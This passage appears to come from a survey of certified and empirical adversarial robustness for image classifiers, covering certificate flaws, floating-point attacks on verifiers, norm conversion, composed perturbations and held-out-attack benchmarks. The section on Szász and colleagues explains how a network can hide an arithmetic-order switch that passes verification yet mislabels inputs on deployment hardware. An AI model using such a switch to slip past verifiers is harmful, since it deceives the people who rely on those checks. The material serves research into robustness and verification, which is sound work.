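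On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions and the proxy approved 56.1%. The proxy needed 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label by majority vote, while smoothing needed 2,000. The proxy's measured false-approval rate was 2.29%. Running full smoothing on every image the proxy rejected raised the share of approved predictions to 72.4% and took an average of 829 passes per image.

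The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, approved or not, so if only 56% are approved, up to 9% of approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The error rate can also be higher for a rare class if it is lower elsewhere. The guarantee holds when an attacker chooses the perturbation but need not hold when they choose the population of images, so someone who keeps submitting images from a weak class could succeed more than 5% of the time. In ordinary smoothing, the error rate of 0.001 comes from the evaluator's own random draws and holds for each image separately, so an attacker cannot raise it by choosing particular images.

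Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for uses such as monitoring and auditing large datasets, where a known rate of mistakes is tolerable. The proxy seems a poor choice where one wrong approval can do serious harm. It also depends on future images resembling the calibration set, so it must be recalibrated if the population of images changes.

### A certificate with a missing term

A mathematical mistake can invalidate a proof. In 2026, Walter and colleagues published a certificate based on *flatness*, which describes how gently the loss curves as a network's weights change. Their formula gives a radius within which the loss on an example should not rise by more than a chosen tolerance.

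The formula assumes that training has brought the network to a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero and only the curvature matters. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that training can at best bring the average slope to zero. The slopes for individual examples can cancel without being zero.

His counterexample has one numeric input, x, and three training examples, all with x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and the third to class 0. The best-fitting model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, where the slopes for the two class 1 examples cancel the slope for the class 0 example. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the published formula gives a radius of 0.0299. Moving x from 1 to 0.99 stays within that radius but raises the loss on a class 1 example by 0.00232, about 23 times the tolerance. The certificate therefore fails, because it concerns the loss, even though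 the predicted label stays the same.

Opazo's corrected formula includes the slope for each example, and in this case it gives a radius of about 0.0004, roughly 70 times smaller than the published one. He also tested five image networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 images. When he perturbed their internal features by 0.1% of their length in the steepest direction, the missing slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term. A radius based on curvature alone allowed an increase larger than the tolerance of 0.10 in 24% of cases. These tests show that the missing term matters in trained networks, but they don't measure how often the published certificate fails on real images, because they perturbed features rather than pixels.

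### Errors in certification software

A correct theorem can still give a false certificate if a program computes one of its quantities wrongly. Many Lipschitz methods find a layer's rate of change with the *power method*, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives a rate that is too low, so the program doesn't supply the upper bound on L that the theorem assumes, and the radius comes out too large. If the method underestimates the rate by 2% in each of ten layers, the radius is about 22% too large. Brau and colleagues describe Gram iteration, an alternative that approaches the value from above.

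They also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set as robust at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than this percentage allows.

### Rounding errors and deployment hardware

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find failures inside regions that MIPVerify, the complete verifier in Marro and Lombardi's study, had certified as safe.

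Their attack places an image just inside the certified region.

1. Dim a photograph until MIPVerify can only just certify it, so that a further change in brightness of less than 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the perturbed image within the budget whose correct label has the smallest lead.
3. Add random changes of around 2 × 10⁻⁷, staying inside the ball, until rounding errors push the lead below zero.

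Jia and Rinard applied the method to robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using several CPU and GPU implementations. Each implementation rounds differently, so they had to search for failures in each one separately. The proof did not account for this rounding, and the solver behind MIPVerify also makes rounding errors.

On an unmodified network, this attack needs an image that is only just certified. Discrepancies this small hardly affect the average margins that Marro and Lombardi measured. Still, Jia and Rinard argue that ad hoc patches cannot restore the guarantee, and they note that MIPVerify has occasionally given wrong results on large benchmarks.

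The risk is greater when an attacker supplies the network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploit how the result of a computer's addition can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. The result can also depend on the precision used, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

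An attacker can use such a sum as a hidden switch. Suppose the network behaves normally when the sum is 1 and swaps its labels when the sum is 0. In exact arithmetic the sum is always 1, so a proof about the exact network is correct but doesn't reveal the switch. On hardware that adds the terms in the harmful order, the sum is 0 and the deployed network mislabels most inputs, even without any perturbation. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect their deployment environment in this way, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

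More precise verification does not help, because it proves a more exact statement about a network other than the deployed one. The proofs left out the order of operations, the precision and the hardware. Some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds contain the exact result. The bounds are guaranteed to contain the deployed result only if the verifier also accounts for the order in which the hardware adds, which parallel processors may change from one run to the next.

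Attackers do not always need to plant a switch, since Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which reordering the operations was enough to create adversarial inputs. Searching for attacks on the deployed system automatically includes its real arithmetic, but does not prove robustness. For a proof, Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

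## When robustness to one perturbation family implies robustness to another

A guarantee covers only the perturbation set in its theorem, but inputs to a deployed system may change in other ways. Let S(x) be the modelled set around an input x, and T(x) the set of changed versions of x that can actually occur. If S(x) contains T(x), a model that answers correctly throughout S(x) also answers correctly throughout T(x). An ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 therefore covers any blur or colour change that changes no pixel value by more than 8/255.

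Suppose instead that T(x) contains an image z outside S(x), and let f be any model that is correct throughout S(x). Define another model:

f′(u) = f(u) if u is in S(x), and a wrong label everywhere else.

f and f′ give the same label at every point of S(x), so any fact about the labels there that is true of f is also true of f′. But f′ is wrong at z, so these facts alone cannot show that a model is right at z, however close z is to the edge of S(x).

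The model f′ changes its answer abruptly, but a gradual model can fail in the same way. Suppose S(x) is a ball of radius ε and the model's score at u is r − ‖u − x‖, with r slightly larger than ε. This score never changes faster than the distance from x, yet it is positive throughout the ball and negative just beyond it.

For a whole test set, f′ must keep the right label in the sets around all the test images, and the argument works if z lies outside all of these sets. A rotated photograph normally does, because to fall inside an ℓ∞ ball around another test photograph, it would have to match that photograph to within 8/255 at every colour value. To extend a guarantee to images outside these sets, an evaluator needs some further fact about the model.

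### Converting between norms

When S and T are both balls, the evaluator can check inclusion by arithmetic. For a perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂.

The left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one value changes, and the right-hand ones do when all values change by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The table gives the largest ball of each kind that fits inside the guaranteed one.

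| Guarantee | ℓ∞ radius covered | ℓ2 radius covered | ℓ1 radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 at 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 at 1.74 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

An ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.031, because a larger ℓ2 perturbation can change a single value by more than 8/255. Conversely, an ℓ2 guarantee needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ ball. The largest smoothing radius in the previous section's worked example was 0.95, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about 4.4/255.

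At the common budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, neither ball contains the other. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) ran ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks on ordinarily trained networks. At the radii they used, none of the failures found by either attack lay inside the other attack's ball.

Conversion is always valid, but a converted certificate can be much weaker than one computed directly for the target measure. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓ_p Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares the two methods. One of its measures, ℓ1/2, adds the square roots of the changes and squares the total, so a change concentrated in a few values measures smaller than the same total change spread over many. An ℓ1 certificate of 3.2 converts to an ℓ1/2 radius of about 10. At that radius on CIFAR-10, the best converted certificates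 covered 42.69% of images and the direct ones covered 56.74%. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap also includes the benefit of training for the target measure.

### An ℓ2 certificate for an ℓ∞ attacker

Li had to deal with this mismatch in a security application in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (July 2026). Li fine-tuned two language models, each with eight billion parameters, to recognise attacks in network traffic. The system turns measurements of each connection into text, which the model classifies. An attacker can directly set some of these features, such as port numbers and packet sizes, and the threat model lets each of them change by up to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 on a normalised scale. This is an ℓ∞ budget, but the certificate, which comes from randomized smoothing, is in ℓ2.

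With k controllable features, covering the smallest ℓ∞ budget, 0.05, takes an ℓ2 radius of 0.05√k. An ℓ2 radius of 0.05 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.010–0.013, depending on k. Li reports the share of inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly and certifies at each radius.

| Dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | Certified at 0.05 (Llama 3, Qwen3) | Certified at the radius needed (Llama 3, Qwen3) |
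|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.187 | 76.2%, 67.5% | 69.4%, 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.250 | 81.7%, 100% | 65.0%, 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.260 | 75.6%, 69.0% | 65.5%, 64.9% |

The figures for RT-IoT2022 come from models retrained with twice as many noisy copies of each example. Before retraining, only 3.0% and 3.6% of inputs reached the necessary radius.

The correction subtracts at most 17 points because k is small. With 27 features, the conversion factor is about 5, compared with 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Larger budgets are much harder to cover. At 0.15, the required radius is between 0.56 and 0.78, but with the noise level and 200 samples behind this table, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of about 0.46, so no input can qualify unless the evaluator adds more noise. Li warns readers not to treat the certificate as full ℓ∞ coverage and leaves a direct ℓ∞ certificate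 to future work.

The certificate also assumes that all other features stay fixed. An attacker who delays packets changes the average time between packets in both directions. Li counts this feature as only indirectly controllable in CIC-IDS-2018 and leaves it out of the modelled set, so the guarantee does not cover such an attack at any radius.

### Adding families to the modelled set

If conversion is too wasteful, a defender can model several families at once. The *union* of two families lets an attacker choose either one for each input. A model that is robust to both families on a given image is also robust to their union on that image, but the percentage of images on which it is robust to each family doesn't determine the percentage for the union. If a model is robust to noise on 60% of images and to rotation on 60%, it could be robust to both on anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on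 how much the two groups overlap.

Robustness to one family can even rule out robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and d weak features. The weak features are random numbers that average η for label +1 and −η for label −1, where η is proportional to 1/√d. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 2η can shift every weak feature to the other label's average but can barely move the strong one. An ℓ1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature but is too small to shift all the weak ones.

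Examples of label +1 after the ℓ∞ attack have exactly the same distribution as examples of label −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both groups, the strong feature usually equals +1 and the weak features average −η. No classifier can tell the groups apart, so any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh caution that results on such simple distributions may not hold for real data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks they trained against several families usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against a single family. The worst case was an MNIST network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. It showed gradient masking in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and its accuracy was only 52% under gradient-free attacks.

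### Between the balls: the convex hull

For a linear classifier, guarantees in two balls extend to some images outside both. If the classifier gives two images the same label, it also gives that label to every image on the line between them. Guarantees in an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball therefore cover their *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of a point from one ball and a point from the other.

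Suppose the ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 and the ℓ1 radius is 55 times as large, about 1.73. Changing one value by about 0.4 and all the others by 4/255 gives an input outside both balls. But this change is halfway between changing one value by 0.8, which the ℓ1 ball allows, and changing every value by 8/255, which the ℓ∞ ball allows. A linear classifier that keeps its label throughout both balls therefore keeps it for this input too.

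Croce and Hein calculated how large a ball in any intermediate norm fits inside the union and inside the hull, for radii at which neither starting ball contains the other. In ℓ2, the radius that fits inside the union is

√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1) ).

For the hull it is √(ε₁ε∞) when ε₁ is a whole multiple of ε∞, and the general formula is slightly longer. With the radii above and 3,072 inputs, the results are:

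| Basis of the guarantee | ℓ2 radius covered |
|---|---|
| Norm conversion from either ball alone | 0.031 |
| Union of the two balls | 0.044 |
| Convex hull of the two balls | 0.233 |

These radii are close to the best case for the hull, since the largest ratio Croce and Hein found between the last two rows for 3,072-dimensional inputs is about 5.3.

The union figure holds for every model because it relies only on inclusion, but the hull figure requires linearity. A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of the input space. Croce and Hein's theorem therefore uses the distances from a correctly classified image to the edge of its region and to the decision boundary inside it, in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The smaller distance in each norm replaces the corresponding radius in the hull formula. A verifier may prove robustness well beyond the region's edge, but that proof implies only the union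 figure. Croce and Hein therefore train networks to push both region edges and decision boundaries away from the training images. Their guarantee covers every ℓp norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, but it does not cover rotations that move an image outside the hull.

### Rotation and noise together

An attacker can also apply one change on top of another, which is called *composition*. For the linear classifier with a score of 24 and every weight equal to +1, darkening every value by 1.5/255 lowers the score by about 18, and noise of up to 1.5/255 per value can do the same. The classifier withstands either change alone, so it withstands their union. Applied together, the two changes can lower the score by about 36, which changes the answer.

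The attack fails if the darkening and the noise have to share one budget, for example with half of each. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for any linear classifier, robustness to a union of two ℓp balls implies robustness to all such mixtures. But in their artificial task, mixing ℓ∞ noise and rotation can cause more errors than letting the attacker choose one or the other, even against a linear classifier.

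In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) let the attacker use the full ℓ∞ budget and the full spatial budget together. They tried a grid of 300 combinations of rotation and shift, kept the most damaging one, and then searched for ℓ∞ noise to add to the transformed image. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four training methods.

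| Perturbations used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Noise | Rotation and shift | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 86.36% | 51.20% | 15.50% | 9.53% | 2.51% |
| Rotation and shift | 95.46% | 0.00% | 82.31% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Union | 86.42% | 47.91% | 76.14% | 46.46% | 7.01% |
| Noise, rotation and composition in random alternation | 85.49% | 48.53% | 77.87% | 48.28% | 33.31% |

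The network trained on the union resisted noise and rotation separately on 46.46% of images, but about 85% of those images failed when the attacker combined them. Evaluating each family, or even their union, would have missed these failures. Including combinations in training raised accuracy under them to 33.31% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point, so much of the weakness came from leaving them out of the modelled set. All these robustness estimates are upper bounds, because a rotation that does little harm alone might do the most harm after the attacker adds noise.

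Rowe and colleagues also prove that no linear classifier beats chance against compositions in an artificial task where accuracy on unperturbed inputs can exceed 99%. This is weaker evidence about composition than it may seem, because Tramèr and Boneh had already shown that no classifier of any kind does much better than chance against the union in almost the same task. An attacker who can compose perturbations can also use every attack in the union.

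The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of perturbation families. In one example from *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022), a network trained against ℓ∞ noise misclassified an image of a warplane whose hue, saturation and rotation had been changed before the noise was added.

### Dai and colleagues' bound for unforeseen attacks

For a typical deep network, an unmodelled attack satisfies neither inclusion nor linearity. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, look for another link between S and a larger set T that contains it. They write L_S for a model's expected loss under the worst perturbation in S, and L̂_S for the same quantity measured on a finite sample. The defender wants to know L_T, and

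L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S).

The last bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the evaluator tests more images. For a given model, testing more images does not change the other bracket, the *threat model generalization gap*.

To bound this gap, Dai and colleagues look at the features h(x), the numbers that a network computes from an image before its final classification step. The *variation* of h across a perturbation set N is the greatest distance between the features of any two images in N(x), averaged over inputs:

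V(h, N) = E max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, with x₁ and x₂ in N(x).

If the classification step is σ-Lipschitz and the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

The worst image in S(x) and the worst image in T(x) both belong to T(x), so on average their features differ by at most V(h, T). The classification step can magnify that difference by at most a factor of σ, and the loss by at most a further factor of ρ.

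The bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose ρσ is 1, L_S is 0.3 and the variation across T is 0.4, so L_T is at most 0.7. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so an average loss of 0.7 is compatible with an error on every image.

Using the bound also requires the variation across T, which a defender cannot measure without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an *expansion function* s, which converts variation across S into a limit on variation across T:

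V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) ) for every feature extractor h that the model class allows.

The function must increase, never fall below its input, and approach zero as its input does. If such a function exists, a defender can tighten the bound by reducing variation across S, even without knowing T.

An expansion function does not always exist. If S contains only the unperturbed image, every h has zero variation across S but may vary across T, and s(0) = 0 cannot bound a positive number. The same problem arises for larger modelled sets, as with the model f′ from the start of this section. When the sets around different inputs do not overlap, unrestricted features can be constant on each S(x) and change just outside it. Without some limit on the model class, no expansion function exists for any T strictly larger than S.

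Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear features, between an ℓp ball and its union with another such ball, if the weights do not stretch some directions far more than others. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, any two images are at most 1 apart. Adding the ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 raises this maximum distance to 3.48, twice the radius of 1.74 in the conversion table, so variation grows by a factor of at most 3.48. By the same reasoning, a factor of 55.4 covers every possible change to a CIFAR-10 image, including replacing it with a picture of something else. The existence of an expansion function therefore guarantees little unless the function grows slowly.

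### Training for low variation

Dai and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty on variation across S to adversarial training. They then measured robust accuracy on S and on its union with each of four other families: two larger ℓp balls, short pixel movements that bend the image, and colour changes. These are the results for a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy | ℓ2 at 0.5, no penalty | ℓ2 at 0.5, with penalty | ℓ∞ at 8/255, no penalty | ℓ∞ at 8/255, with penalty |
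|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 88.49% | 85.21% | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| Training set S | 66.65% | 67.38% | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| S and ℓ∞ at 12/255 | 6.44% | 13.43% | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| S and ℓ2 at 1 | 34.72% | 40.74% | 24.94% | 24.38% |
| S and bending | 0.76% | 34.40% | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| S and recolouring | 66.52% | 67.30% | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| Union of all | 0.33% | 11.77% | 2.48% | 12.59% |

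Without the penalty, the network trained against ℓ2 perturbations kept 66.65% robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks but only 0.33% against the union of all the tested families. Recolouring caused almost no additional failures, while bending fooled the network on nearly every image that had survived the ℓ2 attack. Neither family was part of training, so an evaluator could not have predicted this difference from the ℓ2 result alone. Transfer can be similarly uneven in language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that large models kept most of their learned resistance when an adversarial string moved to the middle of the prompt, but models of all sizes kept little of it when the string moved to the start.

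The penalty raised the ℓ2 network's accuracy on the full union to 11.77% and reduced its accuracy on unperturbed images by about three points. In the main experiment, it improved accuracy on the union in all eight combinations of network, dataset and training set, and reduced accuracy on unperturbed images by between 2 and 13 points. The regularized ℓ2 network still failed on the union for more than four-fifths of the images it classified correctly under attacks from S.

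Choosing the penalty's strength is also hard. The reported strengths range from 0.1 to 1, and accuracy on S hardly changes with the penalty. A defender who cannot test the other families would see ordinary accuracy fall but would not see the benefit.

Enlarging S is an alternative to the penalty. Dai and colleagues also tried perceptual adversarial training, which measures perturbations by a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. At a perceptual radius of 0.5, accuracy on a union of four families was 2.1%. Doubling the radius raised it to 27.8% but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 86.6% to 71.6%. Keeping the radius at 0.5 and adding the penalty gave 24.9% on the union and 85.1% on unperturbed images. They point out that the perceptual set contains a large portion of the tested families, so some of the success of perceptual training comes from this overlap rather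 than from transfer to unmodelled changes.

To look for an expansion function in real networks, Dai and colleagues computed variation for 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 models for each of two training sets. For all four pairs of ℓp sets they plotted, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above every point. However, an expansion function has to hold for every model in the class, and these were all trained similarly. The plots also leave out bending, which caused the largest drop. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether expansion functions exist for neural networks, that their bounds may predict unforeseen loss poorly, and that training with the penalty requires more computation.

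An earlier theoretical paper, *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), replaces the expansion function with a perfect attack oracle, which takes a model and a training example and returns a perturbation that makes the model fail, if one exists. If some model in the class makes no errors under attack, the learner can find a robust one without a description of T. The number of training examples it needs depends on the complexity of the model class, not on T. But the oracle has to search T, so a defender who has only a simulator for S cannot build it.

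## Measured robustness outside the modelled families

Theory rarely predicts how a deep network will behave under perturbations that its developers did not model, so researchers measure it. In a *held-out-family test*, they set aside some known perturbation families and treat them as unmodelled.

1. Divide the available families into a development group and a held-out group.
2. Train the model and tune its settings using only the development group.
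3. Attack the finished model with each held-out family at several budgets.
4. Report the accuracy for each family, the average and the lowest.

Step 2 is easy to break by accident. A developer who compares ten versions of a model on the held-out families and keeps the best has tuned on those families, even if they never appeared in the training data.

Reporting only the average can hide a serious weakness, as in this invented example.

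| Held-out family | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 40% | 75% |
| Recolouring | 35% | 70% |
| Fog | 30% | 62% |
| Bending | 3% | 1% |
| Average | 27% | 52% |
| Worst case | 3% | 1% |

Model B is the better choice if these changes happen by chance and about equally often. An attacker who can choose the family will bend the image, because that nearly always works against either model.

The average also depends on how the evaluator counts families. Splitting blur into three kinds with identical scores would raise model B's average to 60% without any change to the model. The worst case would stay at 1%, and adding more families could lower it but not raise it. The worst case is still only an upper bound on accuracy against the union of the families.

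### ImageNet-UA in 2019

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types against models trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. They concluded that an evaluator needs a wide range of perturbation sizes to judge whether robustness transfers. For example, in their follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations seemed to withstand small bends, but larger bends showed that its robustness had not transferred.

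The follow-up introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with six held-out attacks. Two of them, ℓ1 noise and elastic bending, adapt earlier methods. The other four were new:

- JPEG alters the numbers that a compressed image file stores, instead of the pixels.
- Fog draws fog over the image.
- Snow does the same with snowflakes.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped noise pattern.

All six use gradients to find the most damaging version of the change. Light snow chosen this way exposed more errors than heavy random snow.

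Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with networks trained against the attack in question. For attack A at six sizes, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the best six accuracies after training against A).

For JPEG, the specially trained networks average about 59% accuracy over the six sizes, so a model that scores 50 averages about 30%. The benchmark's main result is the mean score over the six attacks. The table shows some of the 48 models that Kang and colleagues trained.

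| Perturbations used in training | Unperturbed accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ at 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ at 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 at 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 and ℓ2 at 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training against any of these perturbations improved the held-out score. But raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowered the held-out score by almost five points. An evaluator who tested only the modelled family would have picked the 16/255 model, which did worse outside that family. Training against both norms took twice as much computation as training against ℓ2 alone and gained almost nothing.

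Kang and colleagues also tested AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits without using attacks. It raised the mean held-out score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, but the JPEG score stayed at 1.8.

### The revised ImageNet-UA

A 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks. Eight core attacks determine the main score, and developers may use the other 11 for tuning. Four of the core attacks, JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor, were already in the 2019 version. The four new core attacks overlay wood-grain rings (Wood), shift the colours within horizontal bars (Glitch), add coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope) or turn parts of the image into coarse blocks (Pixel). The main score is now the plain average accuracy at a medium perturbation size, so it isn't comparable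 with the 2019 scores.

| Model | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 | Average over the eight attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 at 5 | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
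| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, trained against ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |

The average is 1.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 19.2% for ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network, but neither model classifies any image correctly under the JPEG attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large also gets every image wrong under the ℓ∞ attack, yet its average is higher than that of either adversarially trained ResNet. A model can therefore have a comparatively good average on other attacks without doing well on the usual modelled family.

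DINOv2, the best model in the study, was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. It averaged 27.7%, and its worst result was 14.2%, on Snow. That is far better than the other models' worst results, but an attacker using Snow alone still succeeds on about six images in seven.

### Worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) rank models separately by average and by worst-case performance across attacks. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, recolouring, small shifts in pixel positions, elastic bending, two JPEG attacks, and changes within a perceptual radius.

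The tests were not entirely held out, because the model with the best average was trained against perturbations that cover about 9% of the test conditions. No model was trained against every attack.

The score for each attack again compares the model with a specialist, here a small ResNet-18 trained against that attack at that strength:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy).

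The highest average ratio was 67.76. The highest worst-case ratio, which belonged to a different model, was 3.30, meaning that on one attack this model's accuracy was about one-thirtieth of the specialist's. The specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model's accuracy on that attack was at most 3.3%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so all 16 models did worse than guessing in their worst case.

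The worst-case ranking can also be misleading on its own. The classifier that always answers "cat", with 10% accuracy, would have a ratio of at least 10 and rank first. The problem is milder among real models, but the three with the best worst-case ratios had the lowest accuracies on unperturbed images, around 72%, compared with 88.87% for the model with the best average.

Bending and pixel shifts were generally the hardest types to resist. No model's ratio, averaged over the 20 strengths, exceeded 38.48 for bending or 50.35 for pixel shifts. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that the average ratio generally rose during training while the worst-case ratio fell. Bending caused the fall, since the worst case improved for every other type. A developer watching only the average would have kept training while the attacker's best option became more effective.

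### What has improved transfer

Several changes to training improve results on held-out families, although the evidence is mostly averages. On the CIFAR-10 version of the revised benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, a method that blends structured patterns into the training images. The combination averaged 45.1%, compared with 37.3% for ℓ∞ training alone and 15.0% for PixMix alone. It also raised accuracy on unperturbed images by about two points over ℓ∞ training alone, whereas gains in robustness usually lower that accuracy. On 100 classes of ImageNet, perceptual adversarial training averaged 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best ℓp training. Adding the variation penalty from the previous section raised the average to 29.5%.

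Kaufmann and colleagues also report a gain that is probably smaller than it looks. Training against a union of ℓp balls raised the CIFAR-10 average from 21.4%, for the best single-norm baseline, to 51.1%. But elsewhere in the same paper, a network of the same architecture trained against ℓ2 perturbations reaches 45.8%, and compared with that network the gain is about five points instead of 30.

In MultiRobustBench, adding a million generated images to the training data also improved both the average ratio and accuracy on unperturbed images, but left the worst-case ratio about the same.

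*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is a much broader study of which design choices help. It fine-tunes each of 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets with two robust training methods and three training schedules, which gives 1,440 models. All the robust training uses ℓ∞ perturbations at 4/255.

The study tests 23 types of perturbation. Twelve are the four AutoAttack methods in each of three norms, and the other 11 are random corruptions such as blur, snow and compression. The results combine these into four groups (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and corruptions), with unperturbed images as a fifth. Only the ℓ2, ℓ1 and corruption groups test transfer to an unmodelled family, because the ℓ∞ group has the same budget as in training and the fifth group has no perturbation.

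The best overall configuration was ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network, pretrained on a large labelled image collection and fine-tuned with TRADES. It averaged about 66% accuracy over the five groups and six datasets. On two of the datasets, the best configurations exceeded 80% in every group. Starting from a network already trained for robustness worked best when fine-tuning was brief or limited to the last layer. Ordinary pretraining on large datasets did better with longer fine-tuning of the whole network.

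These results are encouraging for noise and common corruptions, but they do not contradict the near-zero worst cases in MultiRobustBench. The study includes elastic bending only as a random corruption, without an attacker searching for the most damaging bend. Its corruption score is also an average, so a model could fail badly on one of the 11 types and still score well.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also measures whether the same models do well in different groups. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the rankings match exactly. A high correlation can help a developer choose between models, but the developer can learn little from it about how robust the chosen model is. If every model's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks were exactly one-tenth of its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, the correlation would be 1 and all the models would still be fragile. The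 measure also uses the absolute value of each correlation, so a perfect trade-off between two families would count as perfect agreement.

The results on model size conflict. In MultiRobustBench, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had better ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, whereas *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that larger networks transferred better. The 2025 study used pretrained networks and different perturbations, and either could explain the conflict.

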